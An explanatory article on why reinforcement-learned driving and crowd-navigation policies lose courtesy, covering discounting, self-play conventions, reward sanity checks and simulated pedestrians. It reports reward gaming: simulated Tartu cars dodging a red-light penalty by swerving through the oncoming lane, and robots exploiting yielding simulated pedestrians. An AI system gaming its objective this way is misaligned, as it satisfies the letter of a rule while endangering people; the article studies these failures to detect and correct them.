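# Keeping robots courteous when they are trained to maximize reward: driving and crowd navigation

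## What human trajectories show that a task reward leaves out

Robots that move among people, whether cars in traffic or delivery carts on a pavement, have to reach a destination without hitting anyone and behave in a way that the people around them can tolerate. The second requirement was a problem early on. In 1997 and 1998, the tour-guide robots RHINO and MINERVA drove among museum visitors in Bonn and Washington, using software that treated the visitors as obstacles that would not react. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, note that this approach avoids collisions well enough, but that robots built on it tend to block people's paths.

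Many newer robots learn to move by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a reward, a score that the designer assigns to outcomes. The score usually covers reaching the destination and avoiding crashes. Recordings of people driving or walking show much that the score omits, including most of what people would call courtesy.

When a car needs to merge into a lane where another driver is coming up from behind, it can cut in close and make the other driver brake, leave a large enough gap for them to keep their speed, or let them pass and merge behind. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, -1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. All three merges earn +1 because this reward doesn't account for the other driver's braking.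 The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) doesn't either, and differs only in subtracting 0.75 instead of 1 for each collision or departure from the road.

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) simulated this merge with a car that planned for its own safety, speed, comfort and distance to the goal. This objective is richer than the bare reward, but the car still cut in and made the human driver brake. When they added a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver, the car left a larger gap, and when both cars were going slightly faster, it slowed down and merged behind. They then fitted cost functions to NGSIM, a dataset of recorded human driving. A cost that included the other driver's inconvenience reproduced the recorded trajectories significantly better than one without it. So the people in those recordings did not, on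 the whole, drive as if the three merges were equally good.

### How training turns a reward into behavior

The car's *policy*, usually a neural network, maps what the car observes (positions, speeds, lane lines) to what it does (steer, brake, accelerate). *Reinforcement learning*, or RL, adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The simulated car attempts the merge many times, and actions that tend to precede a +1 become more likely.

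RL normally *discounts* reward, so the same +1 counts for less the later it comes. The policy maximizes the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗRₜ, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, a +1 after 38 steps is worth 0.68 at the start, and a +1 after 64 steps is worth 0.53. This breaks the tie between the three merges in the wrong direction, because cutting in earns the most discounted reward if it gets the car to its goal sooner and causes no crash.

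Those step counts come from a comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues. Cars trained on the reward alone finished in 38 steps on average, or just under four seconds. Cars trained on the same reward, plus a penalty for straying from human driving data, took 64. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the hurry to discounting, and point out that a human driver wants to arrive on time, not as early as possible. *SPACeR* (2025) also describes cars that accelerate unnaturally toward their goals, and that swerve too sharply to avoid collisions.

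Whether cutting in causes a crash depends on what controls the other car in the simulator. In *self-play*, a copy of the same policy controls it. If that copy has learned to brake for cars that cut in, cutting in is safe, but this convention developed without any human drivers. In *log replay*, the other car repeats a recorded trajectory and does not react, so it may hit a car that merges too close. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a training setup that can mix some of these replayed cars into self-play to make the scenes less forgiving. *Reactive partners* change their motion in response to the robot. A simple kind follows a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes the car speed up or brake to keep a safe gap from the car ahead.

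*Imitation learning* trains the policy without the task reward. In its simplest form, *behavior cloning*, the designer collects recordings of human merges and trains the policy to assign high probability to what the human did in each recorded situation.

### Safety, legality, courtesy and human-likeness

People use "good driving" to mean at least four properties. Safety is about how likely someone is to get hurt. Legality is compliance with traffic rules. Courtesy means that the robot avoids plans that put extra burdens on other people; more broadly, it includes following local customs for yielding and spacing. Human-likeness is how closely the robot's behavior matches recorded human behavior. The four overlap most of the time, so it is easy to measure one and report it as another.

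A merge can be legal and rude. UN Regulation 157, which UNECE (the UN's economic commission for Europe) issues for automated lane-keeping systems, tells the car to "aim not to" make an approaching vehicle slow down. Where the traffic makes some slowing necessary, the car may not force the other vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap may never fall below the distance that the merging car covers in one second. UN Regulation 171, in the text on EUR-Lex, sets the same limits for systems that assist a human driver. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, write the limit as a minimum distance:

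s = (v_rear − v_car) · 0.4 s + (v_rear − v_car)² / (2 · 3 m/s²) + v_car · 1 s

Here v_car is the speed of the merging car and v_rear that of the car coming up behind. The 0.4 seconds are the other driver's reaction time, assuming that the merging car has signaled for long enough. For a car merging at 100 km/h in front of one doing 120 km/h, the formula gives about 35 metres. At exactly that distance, the driver behind has 0.4 seconds to react and must then brake at 3 m/s² for nearly two seconds. The merge is within the numerical limit, and few drivers would call it polite. The duty to "aim not to" cause braking does express courtesy, but it comes without a number that an engineer could test against. (Regulation is still moving: UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UNECE forum has adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving.)

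Human-like merges can be rude too. Mattas and colleagues examined 7,832 lane changes in highD, a set of trajectories recorded on German highways, and found that the driver left less room than the formula requires in 43% of them. The rule does not apply to human drivers, so these merges did not violate it. A gap below the limit also does not prove that anyone was inconvenienced, and hasty merges were more frequent where traffic was breaking down. Still, a policy that matched these recordings perfectly would leave less room than the formula requires about as often as the human drivers did.

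The rolling stop is human-like and illegal. Drivers slow down at a stop sign, see nobody coming and continue without fully stopping. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports a secondhand story of a driverless Waymo doing this. A woman heard it from a friend, so it is weak evidence about Waymo's cars, but it describes the habit well.

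A driver can break a traffic law without creating danger. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a self-play driver whose reward deliberately contained no penalty for crossing a stop line, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle at the intersection that the car needed to interact with. In another 24%, the car did stop for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. An evaluator who counted only collisions would have missed most of these violations, and counting the violations alone would not have shown that most of them were not dangerous.

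A courteous act can be unsafe. A driver who brakes on a fast road to let someone out of a side street may be hit by the car behind. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Waymo staff, never counts unsafe behavior as good driving, however courteous it is, but allows that safe behavior can be good driving even if it is discourteous. A planner following this rule would fix the safety requirements first, then choose the courteous option among those that meet them. The rule is a sensible default, though it leaves open how small a risk has to be before courtesy may outweigh it.

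Driving like a human can conflict with driving safely. People speed, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a figure of 12,000 deaths in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2022. Conversely, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that policies trained by RL alone may be "technically safe but unnatural". Such cars can struggle to make progress where driving depends on coordinating with other people.

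Fraade-Blanar and colleagues borrow a distinction from social philosophy between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others ought to do. A human-likeness score measures how well a robot meets empirical expectations, but courtesy depends mostly on normative ones. Courtesy also varies by place. A lane change that counts as an aggressive cut-off in one region may be expected and necessary in another.

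### What the recordings add

Despite these reservations, human trajectories hold information that the task reward lacks, such as who yields when either could go first. In another of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming human driver. If it plans only for itself, it turns at once and makes the human brake, but with the penalty for inconvenience it waits in the middle of the intersection. Neither version crashes, so both would earn a reward for arriving without a collision. Recordings of real left turns show which option people choose and how large a gap they wait for before turning.

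Spacing and pace are just as visible in human trajectories. Cornelisse and colleagues compared cars trained only on reward with recorded human drivers. The cars followed roughly the human route, with a sideways error of 2.4 metres, but were far ahead of the drivers, with an error of 13.3 metres along the direction of travel.

A task reward also leaves out pure conventions, such as the side on which two people pass each other. Left and right work equally well as long as everybody picks the same one. A robot that has learned through self-play to pass on the left coordinates perfectly with its copies but badly with pedestrians who keep right. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a related failure, the "reciprocal dance", in which a robot fails to predict a person's motion, surprises the person, and the two sidestep back and forth. A designer can't work out which side to choose from the goals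 of arriving and not crashing, but a few hours of recordings from the building where the robot will operate would probably show it.

Trajectories show what drivers did, but not why. A driver who leaves a large gap may be thinking of the person behind or of their own rear bumper. The NGSIM result is some evidence that drivers consider the other person, because adding a term for that person improved the fit of a cost function that already included the driver's own safety. The motive may not matter to a builder who only wants the robot to leave the gap. It matters in situations the recordings don't cover, because the two motives can then call for different behavior.

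### Why copying people is not enough

If the recordings contain the courtesy, the obvious plan is to clone them and drop the reward. This fails for two reasons.

One problem with cloning human drivers is that small errors compound. Suppose the cloned car drifts 20 centimetres closer to its neighbor during a merge than any recorded driver did. It now has no human example to copy, so it has to guess its next action, and a poor guess takes it further from the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this problem back to 1988. When actions are discrete, like moves in a board game, the gap between training error and execution error provably grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

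The worst case is much worse for continuous actions such as steering and braking. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system damps out disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and predictable. Their proof constructs two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's way of steering the first would destabilize the second, and vice versa. A learner that did nothing would be stable in both, but any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert fails in at least one.

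This result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not imply that every car trained by behavior cloning will veer off the road. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that behavior cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In their experiments, it also helped to use a diffusion policy, which can represent several actions for the same situation, and to have the policy commit to short sequences of actions instead of one at a time.

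The other reason is that nothing in the training objective penalizes collisions, which would be a problem even if errors did not compound. Behavior cloning rewards agreement with the human's action, so a steering error of a given size counts about the same whether it sends the car toward an empty shoulder or a cyclist. Recorded drivers also rarely get into serious trouble, so the data has few examples of how to get out of it. Lu and colleagues, who trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, found that their imitation-only policies got substantially worse as the test scenarios became harder.

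Imitation-based driving models cause fewer collisions when they learn from more human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues tested one such model against replayed human traffic and counted at-fault collisions, the ones that the tested car itself caused. The model caused a collision in 12.5% of scenarios after learning from 30 minutes of human driving, 3.3% after 30 hours, and 1.6% after the full 52 days. The last step roughly halved the collision rate but took about forty times as much data.

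The builder has recordings that include courteous behavior and a reward that penalizes what must not happen. The first step is to find out which courtesies a reward-trained car has lost, since a car that merges badly may still yield well at intersections. The next is to choose the simulated people, because a car that trains only with partners who always brake has no incentive to leave them room. The builder can then add the missing terms to the reward, either by writing a penalty for inconveniencing others or by inferring the terms from recordings, and can also train on imitation and reward together. Tests have to score safety, human-likeness and courtesy separately, as the stop-sign and German lane-change examples show. Someone also has to decide which human habits the robot should copy, which is easy for leaving the following driver enough room to keep their speed but harder for rolling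 stops.

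## Finding out which courtesies a reward-trained driver has lost

Sisask and colleagues trained their self-play driver on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In tests on that map, it nearly always turned from the correct lane, but it stopped for only 39% of the pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. At intersections, hiding the stop line made almost no difference to which car gave way. Training on reward evidently removes some courtesies and leaves others, so a builder has to find out which are missing. Courtesies can be lost because discounting future rewards makes cars hurry, because self-play settles on conventions that people do not use, or because a car satisfies a written rule while defeating its purpose.

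### Hurry

At the illustrative discount of 0.99 per step used earlier, arriving is worth 0.683 after the fast trip in Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison (38 steps) and 0.526 after the slow one (64 steps). Suppose that the slow trip never ends in a crash, that the fast one does with probability p, and that a crash costs 1, undiscounted. The fast trip is worth

(1 − p) · 0.683 − p · 1

which is more than 0.526 as long as p is below 0.157 / 1.683, or 0.093. An optimizer would accept about 9 percentage points of added crash risk to arrive 2.6 seconds earlier.

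This is the most risk the reward would justify, and trained cars may take much less. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward-only cars collided in 1.0% of test scenarios when they drove among copies of themselves, so hurrying probably caused few crashes there.

The same arithmetic applies to waiting. Letting a pedestrian cross might take two seconds, or 20 steps, which reduces the value of all later rewards by 18%. If the reward function has no term for the pedestrian, nothing offsets this loss.

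Discounts are easy to misread because they apply per step, and simulators use steps of different lengths. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a self-play system built at Apple, which uses a discount of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. At that rate, a reward about three and a half minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. With a discount of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a reward only seven seconds away is already halved. With Gigaflow's discount, the crash calculation gives 0.4 percentage points instead of 9.

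Even a small discount adds up over a long wait. A Gigaflow car would lose the same 18% at a 60-second red light that is lost in two seconds in the example above. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, citing the "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization". They report that the trained cars also wait at much longer lights.

The reward itself can also make a car hurry. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found published driving reward functions that reward speed, acceleration or overtaking, and others that penalize every time step or standing still. If a car loses 0.01 per step and 1 for a crash, waiting 100 steps behind an obstacle loses as much reward as hitting it. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car with such a reward may crash rather than keep waiting.

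### Conventions that only copies share

Two cars approach an intersection where only one can go first. If both go, they crash and each loses a point. If one waits, both reach their goals, and the reward is the same whichever car waits, apart from a small discount for the waiting car.

Self-play starts from nearly random behavior. Suppose cars coming from the left happen to wait slightly more often in the first few thousand encounters. Going first is then a little safer for cars from the right, so they learn to do it more. That makes going first more dangerous for cars from the left, so they learn to wait more. Eventually every copy follows this convention and nobody crashes, although the priority signs did not influence it. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a car instructed only to arrive safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

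A car that relies on such a convention should drive well among copies of itself but worse among unfamiliar drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained cars through self-play for 10¹¹ steps and evaluated saved versions along the way. With a simple reward covering goals, collisions and leaving the road, the cars caused almost no collisions among copies. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the at-fault collision rate was an order of magnitude higher, and further training did not steadily reduce it. A richer reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

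These results show that the cars depended on how their training partners behaved. The results are weaker evidence about driving among people, because the Intelligent Driver Model is a formula. Distelzweig and colleagues' simple-reward car did worst when it drove among replayed human drivers, but replayed drivers can't brake for other cars, so some of those collisions might not have happened on a real road.

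Self-play does not always produce cars that can cope only with their copies, however. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents a self-play method called NOMAD and tests it alongside cars that are not its copies, first in log replay and then in *cross-play*, where cars from separate training runs, started from different random numbers, drive together. NOMAD kept its advantage in both tests.

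Cross-play can miss some lost courtesies, however. Two training runs that share a simulator and a reward may produce drivers with the same non-human habit, such as ignoring stop lines, that then drive together without trouble. A builder who uses cross-play should also check the drivers' habits directly.

### Rules kept to the letter

A designer who wants cars to obey a rule has to write it as a test that the simulator can run. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a traffic light is a colored line across the lane that enters the intersection. A car receives a penalty if its outline touches the line while the light is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, and some of the trained cars avoided the penalty by swerving into that lane, passing the end of the line and entering the intersection.

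Sisask and colleagues found the behavior when they tested their cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with standard test routes. They inspected 110 red-light violations by hand, and in about 16% of them the car had bypassed the line through the oncoming lane. In the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. Training allowed this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not yet fully entered the intersection. Counting violations alone would have overestimated the cheating about sixfold and wouldn't have shown how it worked.

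### What the Tartu cars learned

Sisask and colleagues want to deploy their driver on real streets in Tartu, and they trained it on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode put 32 vehicles into a 200-metre square, most of them moving under the control of the same policy, along with pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths. The reward had these terms, where v is the car's speed in metres per second:

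| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C · (1 + 0.1v), with C from 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −C · (1 + 0.1v), with C from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red traffic-light line | −C, with C from 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −C per step, with C from 0 to 0.01 |
| Position in the lane | A small amount per step, highest near the center |
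| Direction of travel | A small bonus per step for following the lane, a penalty for facing against it |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or faster | Up to +0.00025 per step |

Each penalty has its own weight, C. The simulator drew these weights separately for each car and included them in the policy's input, so that the training traffic contained both careful and reckless drivers. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum, so the results below describe the car that was penalized most heavily for a crash.

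Nothing in the table covers giving way. A car can cross a stop or yield line, drive past a waiting pedestrian or force someone to brake without losing reward, as long as nobody collides. The lack of a penalty for crossing stop lines was deliberate, as described earlier.

Sisask and colleagues tested whether yielding had emerged anyway by building 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The side road had a stop line, so the car on it was supposed to yield. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road yielded instead.

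They then hid the stop lines and ran all 63 scenarios again. The yielding changed in only one, where the side-road car unexpectedly waited, although it had gone first when it could see the line. The small effect of hiding the lines makes sense because crossing them carried no penalty in training, and the other cars were copies that didn't respect them either, so the lines did not help predict what those cars would do. Something else must have determined who went first, perhaps speed or the angle of approach, but the experiment does not identify it.

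The crosswalk tests gave a more mixed result. The car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios in which a pedestrian was waiting at the side of the road. Sisask and colleagues then made the pedestrians walk across on a fixed path. The car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. The researchers count the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives a rate of 85%.

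Collision avoidance could explain much of this difference. A person already walking may end up in front of the car, while a person standing at the curb is not in the way. The car may have stopped for some of the waiting pedestrians because the pedestrians in training crossed the road, which would make anyone near the road a possible obstacle. If so, the car is courteous only to people it might hit, and it is most likely to ignore someone who politely waits.

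The car still followed other customs. In 128 scenarios that started it in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. For right turns, it changed lanes almost immediately in about 90% of cases, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. A test that checked only the final lane would have missed this delay.

In the CARLA runs, the car drove among cars that do not share the convention. Two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles occurred because it did not yield at a four-way stop. It also got stuck in 17% of the scenarios. In some of these, it had pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both braked without making room. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The dangerous stop-sign violations described earlier fit this pattern.

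### Why Gigaflow did better

Gigaflow also trained its cars purely by self-play, without human driving data, and they hardly ever broke these rules in CARLA. The table compares Gigaflow with a Transformer (a type of neural network), the better-analyzed of Sisask and colleagues' two models. Lower is better in the last three columns, which are rates.

| CARLA benchmark | Model | Driving score (of 100) | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations | Vehicle collisions |
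|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing routes | Tartu | 29 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Testing routes | Gigaflow | 93 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| LAV | Tartu | 17 | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu | 23 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 92 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The two models collided with other vehicles at similar rates, and the Tartu model's rate was lower on the testing routes. But their records on red lights and stop signs differed greatly. So self-play can produce a car that follows traffic rules, but you can't tell from its collision rate whether it does.

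Scale is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Gigaflow's networks have 6 million parameters and trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving, while the Tartu Transformer has about 640,000 parameters and trained on 57 years. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that many difficult skills, such as merging three streams of traffic into one, appeared only after roughly the first 10% of training, which is already more experience than either Tartu model had. Network size may matter less than the amount of training, because Sisask and colleagues tried larger networks in early experiments and saw little improvement.

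Scale is a poor explanation for why the driver stops at stop signs, though. If neither the reward nor the other cars' behavior gives it a reason to stop at the line, it is hard to see why more practice would. The reward may explain it, but the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent. The main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, whereas the appendix describes one only for crossing a stop line at a red light. If the main text is right, the penalty largely explains the stopping.

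The maps also favored Gigaflow, because it trained on variants of CARLA's own maps and the Tartu models had not trained on them. Gigaflow also did well on real-world maps in the nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks, but those results provide little evidence of whether it follows traffic rules. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations, and that the score they use for Waymax combines only progress, collisions and leaving the road.

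Gigaflow's training traffic was also less dependable. Up to 5% of its cars occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason, so a car that counted on cooperation would have crashed more. The randomized weights made some drivers in the Tartu traffic reckless, but Sisask and colleagues describe no cars that failed in these ways. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's robustness to its randomized reward weights, but the Tartu training also randomized its weights, so they cannot fully explain it.

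The discount might matter too. In Waymax, Gigaflow covered 107% of the distance the recorded human drivers covered in the same time, and the Tartu Transformer covered 120%. A gentler discount would produce a difference in this direction, but the main text on the Tartu models does not give their discount, and the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate its effect.

Sisask and colleagues believe they modeled red lights and the penalty for running them very similarly to Gigaflow, and they cannot explain Gigaflow's near-perfect record at red lights. An experiment that changed one factor at a time could settle most of these questions. Extending the red line across the whole road would be an easy first step, but it would close the loophole without explaining why Gigaflow's cars never exploited it.

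Gigaflow's results also do not show how courteous its cars are. CARLA counts crashes, rule violations, wrong turns and delays, but not how often a car makes another driver brake. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report a test of who yields to whom.

### Testing for lost courtesies

The stop-line experiment is easy to turn into a general procedure. The tester first lists the courtesies that people expect where the robot will drive. For each one, the tester records the cue a human driver uses to judge who should give way, such as a stop line, a turn signal, a lane that ends, or a pedestrian facing the road.

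The next step is to build scenes in which somebody has to yield. Sisask and colleagues did this by placing two cars on a collision course. Otherwise, both cars may pass through without either giving way, which leaves no yielding to count.

Run every scene twice, once with the cue and once without it, and change nothing else. If the policy picks its actions at random from a distribution, use the same random numbers in both runs. Then count who yields:

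- If the right car yields and the result changes when the cue disappears, the policy uses the cue.
- If the right car yields both times, the policy is probably responding to something that usually goes along with the cue, such as a narrower side road. It may then fail at an intersection where the side road is wide.
- If the wrong car often yields both times, as in Tartu, the courtesy is missing.

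Repeating each scene with the two cars' speeds and distances swapped would help show what the policy does respond to. If the car that arrives first always goes first, the swap will change which car goes first.

The number of scenes limits what we can conclude from a null result. A change in one of 63 scenes is a rate of 1.6%, but if the scenes were a random sample of such intersections, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That is enough to conclude that the Tartu policy mostly ignores stop lines, but it would not be enough to approve a car for the road.

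Each of the three mechanisms needs its own version of this test. To test for hurry, a tester can lengthen the wait by holding the light red for 10, 30 and 90 seconds or sending more pedestrians across, and record when the car stops waiting. To test for private conventions, the tester can replace one of the two cars with a policy from another training run, a rule-based car or a replayed human. To find loopholes, somebody has to watch the recordings, as with the 110 red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues tested rule-following in only one of their two models because of the manual work involved.

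### Reading the reward

Some lost courtesies are visible in the reward before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for rewards, four of which are directly useful for courtesy. The checks are older than the self-play systems above but still apply to them, and they require only arithmetic.

The simplest method is to look for attributes missing from the reward. A reward is unaffected by any outcome it does not measure, so the builder can go through the list of courtesies and check which reward term, if any, changes when the car violates each one. In the Tartu table, no term changes when the car drives past a waiting pedestrian.

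Another check is to take two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and see whether the reward ranks them that way too. Knox and colleagues compared crashing halfway through a trip with staying parked. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score.

For courtesy, the pair could be the polite and the rude merge from earlier, which score equally under the bare reward. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because they treat it as part of the learning method. A builder should calculate each merge's total reward with and without the discount. If the rude merge scores higher only with the discount, the discount is causing the hurry. If it scores higher even without the discount, the reward itself needs fixing.

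The check on risk uses three trajectories, where A is a crash, B is staying parked and C is a successful trip. It looks for the probability of success p at which the reward is indifferent between parking and driving:

G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A)

If the total reward for a trajectory, G, is 0 for parking, +1 for success and −1 for a crash, driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of a crash, p, is 0.5. The reward therefore favors driving whenever the risk of a crash is lower than that. A designer who would rather leave the car parked than accept one crash in 10,000 trips needs a crash penalty of about 10,000, with the other two rewards unchanged. None of the nine published rewards set a stricter limit on crash risk than the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

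A driver crashes so often early in training that a large crash penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driver improves.

The check for loopholes starts with a recorded trajectory in which someone has already seen bad behavior. The tester changes the trajectory as little as possible to remove that behavior, then compares the two scores. In the red-light case, a car can avoid the penalty either by waiting or by swerving around the line, but swerving gets it to its next waypoint sooner. Swerving therefore scores higher unless the lane terms subtract more than the saved time adds. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

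The other four checks, which concern how designers build and report rewards, are for hints about how to drive mixed in with the outcomes that matter, terms that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. The warning about hints is relevant to anyone about to add a courtesy term. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

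*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behavior agrees with a person's, and cautions that the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. For courtesy, the choice of examples matters as much. If every pair of examples includes a crash, a reward can agree with people completely and still have no term for making another driver brake.

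## Choosing the simulated people the robot trains with

A reward with no term for other people can still produce a careful robot if careless driving leads to crashes during training. How often it does depends on how the simulated people respond. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian are heading for the same spot in a corridor. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, the robot gets the most reward by driving straight on. If they never react, the robot collides with them when it drives straight on, so it learns to wait or go around.

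### How simulated pedestrians avoid each other

Most crowd simulators move their pedestrians with a hand-written rule. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulator with seven earlier ones, five of which use the social force model, ORCA or both. The social force model treats pedestrians as particles that repel each other. ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) makes any two pedestrians share the work of avoiding a collision.

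At every time step, an ORCA pedestrian checks whether its current velocity and a neighbor's would make them collide within the next few seconds. If so, it calculates u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. Each of the two is responsible for half of u. For a pedestrian with velocity v_A, the permitted new velocities v are those that satisfy

(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0

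where n is a unit vector pointing out of the set of colliding velocities. Every neighbor adds one such condition. The pedestrian then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one that would take it straight to its goal.

ORCA assumes that both sides cooperate, but a robot that never gives way can leave the pedestrian to do nearly all the avoiding. If two pedestrians walk toward each other and need 0.4 m/s of sideways relative motion to avoid a collision, each moves aside at 0.2 m/s, in opposite directions. If a robot that keeps going straight replaces one of them, the remaining pedestrian's 0.2 m/s is no longer enough, so at each later step the pedestrian adds half of what is still missing. If the required change stayed at 0.4 m/s, the pedestrian would have made 94% of it after four steps, which is one second in a simulator with quarter-second steps.

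*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced CrowdNav, a simulator that several later groups adapted. ORCA pedestrians start on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and cross to the opposite side while the robot tries to get through. The robot receives +1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. If the robot's preferred speed is 1 m/s, the discount makes arriving one second later worth 10% less. The robot therefore loses reward when it goes around people, but not when it makes them go around it, as long as it stays at least 20 centimetres away.

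### Making the robot invisible

One remedy is to simulate pedestrians who avoid each other but walk as if the robot were not there. Crowd-navigation researchers call this the *invisible* setting. In the *visible* setting, pedestrians respond to the robot as they do to each other.

Chen and colleagues used both settings, for reasons other than courtesy. They used the invisible setting as a "clean testbed" for whether a robot could anticipate people without influencing them, and they described the visible setting as more realistic. A robot running ORCA failed badly when it was invisible, because it made only half of each correction and the simulated people didn't make the rest.

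The argument that an invisible robot learns better manners seems to have come two years later. In *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) made the robot invisible to the simulated people so that it could not learn an extremely aggressive policy that forces everyone to yield and still earns a high reward. They give this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental result, though the ORCA arithmetic above makes it plausible.

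Later researchers have kept this setting for the same reason. In *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, Zhou and Garcke (2024) kept the robot invisible to the simulated people because it might otherwise head too directly for its goal and get too close to them. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, Li and Garcke (2026) also use pedestrians who ignore the robot, so that it cannot exploit their cooperation. Their simulator, CrowdNav++, comes from *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*. In that paper, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) also predicted where people were heading and trained the robot to keep out of their intended paths.

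Making the robot invisible to the simulated people removes its incentive to barge, but it creates other problems. The robot never experiences a person shifting slightly to let it through, so it cannot learn when to accept that courtesy or how to return it. It also learns that standing still is dangerous, although in a real corridor stopping is often the most considerate thing it can do. Pedestrians in CrowdNav++ walk at up to 1.5 m/s and the robot drives at 1 m/s at most, so someone who ignores it can walk into it from behind.

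The third problem is that the simulator cannot measure whether the robot would make people change course, because the simulated people do not react to a robot that is invisible to them. The robot gets the same reward for cutting just in front of a person as for passing behind, unless the reward penalizes entering personal space.

A robot that gets no help from a crowd also has good reason to avoid it altogether. CrowdNav++ places 20 pedestrians in a square 12 metres wide but does not stop the robot from leaving it. Li and Garcke found that the robot had left the square in 16% of successful runs with the CrowdNav++ policy and 20% with their own. The figure was 32% for ORCA, which is not trained on reward, so reward training is not the only cause. The success rates therefore included runs in which the robot had partly bypassed the crowd. Li and Garcke then added walls and counted touching one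 as a collision.

### The freezing robot

A planner's predictions about people can also be too pessimistic. Many planners first predict where everyone will walk and then look for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. Mavrogiannis and colleagues explain that if the predictions treat each person as moving independently of others, the uncertainty about where people will be grows until it covers the whole space. The planner then finds no safe path, and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010.

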